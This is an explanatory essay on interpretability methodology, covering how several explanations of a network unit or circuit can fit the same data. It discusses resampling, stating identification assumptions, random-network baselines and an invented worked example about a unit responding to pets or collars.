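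The 75 circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits from the two bands of more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. If each circuit is meant as a complete account of how the model copies, the accounts are rivals and the smaller ones are worse. The experiment is evidence against a separate mechanism for rare words, at least at the level of connections between components. It did not test for differences between positions in the prompt or between features inside a component.

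A lenient test can also make different circuits look equivalent. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five kinds of prompt, accuracy rose from 12–62%, depending on the model, to 51–99%. This restored connections that ACDC had removed, including some that differed between the circuits.

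### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some people think that we don't need to choose between explanations that work. Their argument has three premises:

1. The purpose of explaining a network is to predict and control what it does.
2. Two explanations that fit the evidence equally well are equally good for prediction and control.
3. If two explanations serve their purpose equally well, we don't need to know which is true.

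An explanation therefore need not be unique. This argument has its origins in constructive empiricism, a view in the philosophy of science that a theory must get observable results right but need not describe what lies behind them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this view to sparse autoencoders, whose features we could use for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. Méloux and colleagues see a similar idea in the dispute over "illusory" directions, where Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations can still be used to predict and control the model.

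The second premise is weak. Two explanations that fit equally well have made equally good predictions so far, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. Aliased explanations diverge only on discordant inputs, and the data contained none.

The inputs on which two explanations differ are often the ones that matter most. In Jayabahu's game, "truth" and "prescribed answer" differed only on rival trials, which are the trials a lie detector is meant for.

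An explanation can predict a network's output correctly for every possible input and still fail when someone uses it to control the network. Someone who believes that the network with two copies of X works through A alone will predict all its outputs correctly. But if they switch off A to stop the network from outputting 1, its output will not change.

A defender of the argument can limit the purpose, for example to sorting photographs from the same source without editing the network. The second premise is then true, or nearly so, and the conclusion follows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view of this kind, in which researchers can choose which questions an explanation should answer, but which explanation answers them best is a matter of fact. The explanation still has to state the limit, because a name like "pet detector" doesn't show that nobody has tested the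 unit outdoors.

Others reject the first premise because they want to know which algorithm the network really runs. They too need evidence that singles out one algorithm, so both sides have a reason to look for discordant inputs and informative interventions. In practice, the two sides disagree only about explanations that would pass every possible test equally well.

### Choosing without new inputs

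Sometimes the discordant inputs are too expensive or nobody can produce them. Researchers then have to choose on other grounds, and Bayes' rule shows what such a choice depends on:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B).

If A and B are aliased, and we expect the unit to activate equally reliably under each, both give the data the same probability. The likelihood ratio is 1 for any number of inputs, so the data don't change the odds between A and B. Any preference for A must come from another source, and its value depends on whether that source is independent of the correlation.

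The most popular tie-breaker is simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call an explanation E "hard to vary" if no small edit improves

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

where accuracy means the probability that E gives to the data. Explanations that fit aliased data equally well have the same first term, so only complexity can separate them. This is a good reason to drop "pet, except on Tuesdays" if nothing suggests that Tuesdays matter.

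Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing the first measure with the second avoided unwanted feature splitting in sparse autoencoders.

The length of a description also depends on the code. In an efficient code, common words are short. Suppose we base the code on photo captions, in which one concept in 16 is "pet" and one in 256 is "indoors". "Pet" then takes 4 bits and "indoors" takes 8. If we treat each extra bit as halving the odds, we favour "pet" by 16 to 1, only because people who write captions use "pet" more often than "indoors".

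The simplest explanation can also be false. In the network with two copies of X, "A alone" and "B alone" are simpler explanations than "both A and B", but they are wrong. Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders likewise tends to produce complicated rules rather than simple ones.

Prior plausibility helps if it comes from separate evidence. Suppose a researcher has tested 200 other units in the same layer on photographs of pets outdoors and of empty rooms, and 180 responded to the pets and 20 to the rooms. Odds of 9 to 1 for "pet" are a reasonable starting point for the next unit. If the researcher instead named those 200 units using photographs in which every pet was indoors, the names have the same ambiguity, and the 9 to 1 odds give no reason to prefer "pet".

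A few inputs on which two explanations disagree can overturn even well-founded odds. Suppose a unit behaves as its correct explanation predicts on 95% of photographs, with independent errors, and the odds start at 9 to 1 for "pet" over "indoors". If the unit is active on a photograph of a kitchen with no pet, this multiplies the odds for "indoors" by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and makes them about 2 to 1 in favor of "indoors". Activity on a second such photograph makes them about 40 to 1.

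Researchers may also consider what the network was trained to do, which is most useful for ruling out an explanation. A network can't have learned to rely on something absent from its training data, such as the microscope artifact in Rane and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment.

What a network was trained to do is weaker evidence, because a network can succeed by using any feature that predicts the right answer. Rane and colleagues' brain-scan network, for example, relied mainly on sex. If the training data and the probing data share the same correlation, the training task adds no new evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because only six of their ten small transformers passed the checks, even though they designed the task to produce two separate mechanisms.

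Agreement between methods is convincing to the extent that the methods can go wrong independently. If pets and indoor scenes always appear together in the probing data, then agreement on "pet" among intersection over union, correlation and human raters gives no further reason to prefer "pet" to "indoors", because all three rely on the same photographs.

Agreement between methods was more informative in the copying experiment. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their comparison using EAP-IG, which ranks connections by estimated importance instead of deleting them one at a time, as ACDC does. The two methods chose substantially different connections, overlapping by 28% to 60% for circuits of equal size. With both methods, however, circuits did only slightly better on their own band, by 2 to 3 percentage points with ACDC and by 1 to 5 with EAP-IG circuits large enough to recover half the model's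 accuracy. An error in how ACDC chooses connections is therefore unlikely to explain the small advantage.

Both methods also show some advantage. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the activations they substituted for deleted connections, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But the three largest models did little better than chance with zeros, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. The two methods also used the same copying prompts, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias in the prompts.

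## How to report several surviving explanations

Sometimes a researcher cannot get a photograph of a dog on a beach and has no independent evidence favouring "pet" over "indoors", so both explanations survive. Publishing only one would leave out part of the result. The researcher can instead publish an explanation set, the list of all candidate explanations still consistent with the evidence. For the pets unit and its six photographs, the set has four members: "pet", "indoors", "pet and indoors" and "pet or indoors".

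Several recent proposals would make such lists, or something close to them, a normal part of a paper. Most were meant to solve other problems, and some would still allow an aliased name.

### Resampling the probing data

The most automatic proposal is Bootstrap Explanation, by Yan and colleagues. It works with any procedure that returns a name for a unit.

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing data, at random and with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
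2. Run the naming procedure on the new dataset and record the winning concept.
3. Repeat until there are 100 winners.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a list until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "dog" wins 60 runs, "pet" 25, "animal" 11 and "fur" 4, the list is "dog", "pet" and "animal", which together cover 96 runs.

Yan and colleagues tried this on three image networks. With Network Dissection on ResNet-50, covering 90% of the runs took an average of 2.1 concepts. On ConvNeXt, a newer network, it took 7.0, and the most frequent name was the result in only 28% of the runs on average. Someone who ran Network Dissection once on ConvNeXt would get a single name for each neuron, with no sign that a slightly different sample would probably have produced another.

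The method's guarantee that its list probably contains the right concept does not cover aliases, which tie in every run. If the program breaks ties by the order of the candidate concepts, it picks the same one each time, so the list has only one member.

Breaking ties at random is worth doing because it would put both names on the list, but it only helps with exact ties. Suppose the data contain a single discordant photograph, on which the unit follows "pet". About 63% of the resampled datasets include this photograph at least once, and "pet" wins there. The other 37% are ties. If "pet" comes first on the list of candidates, it wins those too, so it looks perfectly stable because of one photograph, which may be mislabeled. If "indoors" comes first, it wins about 37% of the runs and both names are reported.

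An explanation can be stable across bootstrap resamples without being identified. More data of the same kind would probably shorten a long list of concepts from Bootstrap Explanation. If the method returns only one concept, it may be correct, or it may be untested because the probing data lacks the necessary inputs.

### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state in words the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions they could make, and the equivalence class that remains. For the pets unit, the quantity might be how much the activation changes when the pet is removed from a scene and everything else stays the same. The researcher has six fixed photographs and so cannot intervene. The equivalence class contains the four rules above. Writing this down makes it clear that the photographs cannot determine the quantity.

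Joshi and colleagues also propose attaching each name to the data behind it. Suppose a feature separates honest texts from dishonest ones, and the honest texts are also more formal. "Honesty" and "formality" then fit equally well, and a different collection of texts might favour either. They therefore treat a label as a property of the feature together with the set of contrasting examples. In practice, this means writing "honesty, as tested on these texts" and naming the texts. This takes no extra work, and a reader who knows the texts may notice that another label fits equally well.

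Joshi and colleagues examined how closely the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers followed the evidence. They rated each claim's method and wording on a three-level scale: association, intervention, and counterfactual (what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different). Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than the method could support. Language models did the classification, with some human checking. The figure is uncertain, since seven models that repeated the work with the same instructions produced figures from 34% to 66%.

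Part of the difficulty is the word "encodes". The study's instructions classify it as a counterfactual claim, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. This inconsistency is a good reason to avoid the verb.

A claim about an aliased concept can pass this comparison. For example, "the unit's activation predicts the label 'pet'" is a true claim of association, supported by evidence of association, but it is equally true of "indoors". The checklist item that would reveal the problem is "Alternatives not ruled out", which authors fill in from their own knowledge. They can list a rival only if they have thought of it or have compared the labels of all their candidates.

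### Naming the assumptions

Economists who make causal claims are expected to state the assumptions those claims depend on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want interpretability researchers to do the same.

- Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
- Name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as swapping activations.
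- List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
- For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
- Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". If a swap changes the output as an algorithm predicts, that validates the algorithm in one respect. Concluding that the network normally works this way also requires assuming that the swap did not activate a dormant route, like the one Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

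Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten well-known papers. None had a section listing them, although six discussed some of them. Five offered a validation score as causal support without separately stating their assumptions, and three more did so in part. The two that did not, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, set out to show how validation scores can mislead.

An extension to 30 papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because two people coded the papers from titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They found no section on identification assumptions in any of the 30, but an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one. They judged that a validation score had replaced a statement of assumptions in 19 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one. Lin and Liu say that their case does not depend on these counts, and they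 are right, because a causal conclusion needs its assumptions however many papers omit them.

The rule applies only to causal claims, and Lin and Liu allow authors to avoid it by describing their results without causal language. A paper that reports "this neuron's activations match 'pet'" would be exempt. The rule would be more useful for aliased concepts if it also covered names. Labeling a unit "pets" assumes that it does not respond to some other concept that coincides with pets in the photographs. An author who had to say what finding would count against this assumption would have to write something like "activity on a photograph of an empty kitchen", and could then test the unit on such a photograph.

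### Comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis again on networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question. The simplest choice is the same network with its weights set at random. If T is the score of the explanation in the real network and B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

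The paper applies this test to BERT, using 20 random versions. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of the trained network, but the difference between them and probes trained on the random networks was not statistically significant at any layer. This is presumably because random layers still preserve some information about which words a review contains. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level.

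This is a demanding test of whether training produced the result, and it would have prevented some published claims about probes. But it cannot separate "pet" from "indoors", because aliases always get the same p-value.

A better comparison for the pets unit would be a network trained to recognise rooms from photographs without pets. Its room detector would score 1 for "pet" on the six photographs, which would show that a score of 1 on them is not evidence of a pet detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* encourages comparisons with specific alternatives as well as with random weights, though this one takes more work.

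The paper also states that better uncertainty estimates do not remove non-identifiability. When several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting the whole equivalence class instead of an arbitrary member.

### A report on one unit

In an invented example, unit 417 of an image network is probed with 10,000 photographs and counts as active on the 950 with the highest activations. A conventional paper would report only "pet, IoU 0.96" for this unit.

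Suppose the researcher starts with "pet", "indoors" and "fur". A colleague looks through the photographs that activate the unit most, lists everything they share, and adds "collar". The four concepts divide the data as follows.

| Photographs | Number | Unit active on |
|---|---|---|
| Furry pets with collars, indoors | 900 | 880 |
| Furry pets with collars, outdoors | 60 | 57 |
| Rooms with no pet, collar or fur | 240 | 6 |
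| Fur with no pet or collar, outdoors | 40 | 2 |
| None of the four concepts | 8,760 | 5 |

"Collar" also has an IoU of 0.96, "fur" has 0.93, and "indoors" has 0.74. The next table compares the candidates in pairs. Its last two columns show the unit's activity on photographs that contain only one of the two concepts.

| Pair | Labels agree | Discordant inputs | Active, first concept only | Active, second concept only |
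|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet, collar | 100% | 0 | no photographs | no photographs |
| pet, indoors | 97.0% | 300 | 57 of 60 | 6 of 240 |
| pet, fur | 99.6% | 40 | no photographs | 2 of 40 |
| collar, indoors | 97.0% | 300 | 57 of 60 | 6 of 240 |
| collar, fur | 99.6% | 40 | no photographs | 2 of 40 |
| indoors, fur | 96.6% | 340 | 6 of 240 | 59 of 100 |

Only 340 different photographs are discordant for any pair, so two people can recheck all their labels in an afternoon.

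The results rule out "indoors", "pet and indoors" and "pet or indoors", because the unit is active on 95% of the photographs of pets outdoors and only 2.5% of those of empty rooms. They also rule out "fur", because the unit is active on only 2 of the 40 photographs of fur without a pet. With so few photographs, the true rate could be as high as 17%, but that is still far below the rate for pets.

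"Pet" and "collar" still explain the unit equally well, since every pet in the data wears a collar and nothing else does. The data also contains no pets without fur, so the unit might require fur as well as a pet.

If we assume that the setting never matters, 32 rules still fit the data. "Pet", "collar" and "fur" have eight combinations, of which the data contain three, and the five untested ones allow 2⁵ = 32 rules. Eight of these rules are simple: "pet", "collar", "pet and collar" and "pet or collar", each with or without the condition that fur is present. Bootstrap Explanation would almost certainly have returned "pet" alone if "pet" came before "collar" on the list.

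Three kinds of new photograph would reduce the eight simple rules to one.

| New photograph | If the unit is active | If the unit is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A furry cat without a collar | "pet" or "pet or collar" | "collar" or "pet and collar" |
| A collar lying on a fur rug | "collar" or "pet or collar" | "pet" or "pet and collar" |
| A hairless cat wearing a collar | fur is unnecessary | fur is necessary |

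The rug is needed to supply fur, because a unit that requires fur will be inactive when the collar is on a bare table, whether or not it responds to collars. Twenty photographs of each kind should be plenty if the unit behaves fairly consistently.

Until someone takes them, the researcher can make this claim:

> In these photographs, unit 417 is active on furry pets wearing collars, both indoors and outdoors. It is rarely active on rooms without pets or on fur without a pet. We do not know whether it responds to the pet, the collar or a combination of the two, or whether it requires fur. Concepts we did not label may also coincide with pets here. We have not tested whether the network uses this unit.

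This wording is longer than "pet", but a photograph of a cat without a collar could not prove it wrong. It also avoids "detects", which readers might take to mean that the choice between the pet and the collar has been settled.

### The cost, and the endless list

A network may have thousands of units, and few researchers will write a paragraph about each. Most of the work does not have to be repeated for every unit, because whether "pet" and "collar" have the same labels depends on the dataset and not on the network. Someone can compare every pair of concepts in a collection such as Broden, which has about 1,200 concepts and so roughly 720,000 pairs, and publish the results so that everyone who uses the collection can look up a concept's aliases. The comparison only requires counting, which a computer can do quickly.

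The statistical checks also take fairly little computation. For one naming method and about 1,200 candidate concepts, Yan and colleagues found that 100 resampled runs added about 30% to the running time, because the network has to process each photograph only once. But with 20,000 candidate words, resampling took longer than computing the activations, which they attribute mainly to a slow scoring formula. Many of the comparisons that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests need no training and at most one more pass through the network.

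Collecting new photographs takes the most work, so it makes sense to do it only for units that someone intends to edit, monitor or cite in an argument about safety. The others can be given a label such as "pet/collar, not separated".

An explanation set is complete only relative to a list of candidates, because one can always invent another rule that fits, perhaps using a concept nobody labeled in the photographs, such as "whiskers" or "food bowl". The researcher should publish the list of candidates and say where it came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about restricting the admissible explanations. Readers should be able to recognise such a restriction as an assumption rather than a finding.

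It also helps to list the untested combinations of concepts instead of the surviving explanations. For unit 417, this means listing five kinds of photograph instead of 32 rules. Contrived rules then need no separate mention, because they differ from the simple ones only on those photographs. Concepts missing from the original concept list are harder to handle. An edit that removes the pet but keeps the collar, furniture and food bowl would test many of them at once, but it would not separate "pet" from "whiskers".

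### Readers who need one answer

Some readers can't use a list of possible explanations. For example, a company may have to tell a regulator how its system works, and giving two alternatives may not meet the requirement.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) proposes a rule for reporting when several explanations survive. The analyst lists every defensible version of the analysis, runs them all, and uses a fixed program to convert each result into a standard statement. The company may file the most common statement only if it accounts for a large enough share of the analyses, such as 80%.

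Mahale tried the rule on GPT-2 Small and the task of completing sentences about two people. Of 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a statement. Of these, 41.1% attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, the most common answer, and 28.5% attributed it mainly to late layers, the next most common. Even in the vaguest version of the statement, which had two possible answers, the more common answer accounted for 73%. The exact shares depend on which analyses produced a statement, and the study covers one model and one task, but a regulator would be right to reject either the early-layer or the late-layer statement.

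This rule seems a sensible safeguard against unstable results, but an aliased name can easily pass it. If every defensible analysis of unit 417 uses the same 10,000 photographs and lists "pet" before "collar", they may all return "pet", and the share of analyses that agree would be 100%. To prevent this, the rule would have to require analysts to vary the photographs too, and at least one collection would need to include pets without collars.

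Readers often need a single prediction or decision, which is easier to provide than a single explanation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a forecast can be identifiable even when the explanation behind it is not. All the surviving rules for unit 417 predict activity on a furry pet with a collar, so a forecast about such pets does not depend on which rule is right. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the degree of identification needed depends on the use, and that classifying inputs requires less than editing individual pieces of knowledge.

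The researcher can check whether the surviving explanations lead to the same decision. For example, a pet-insurance company that wants to sort photographs from the same source as the probing data can use unit 417 now, because the pets in those photographs wear collars. An animal shelter that wants to find stray dogs in street photographs should wait, because many strays have no collar and the unit will miss them if it responds to collars.
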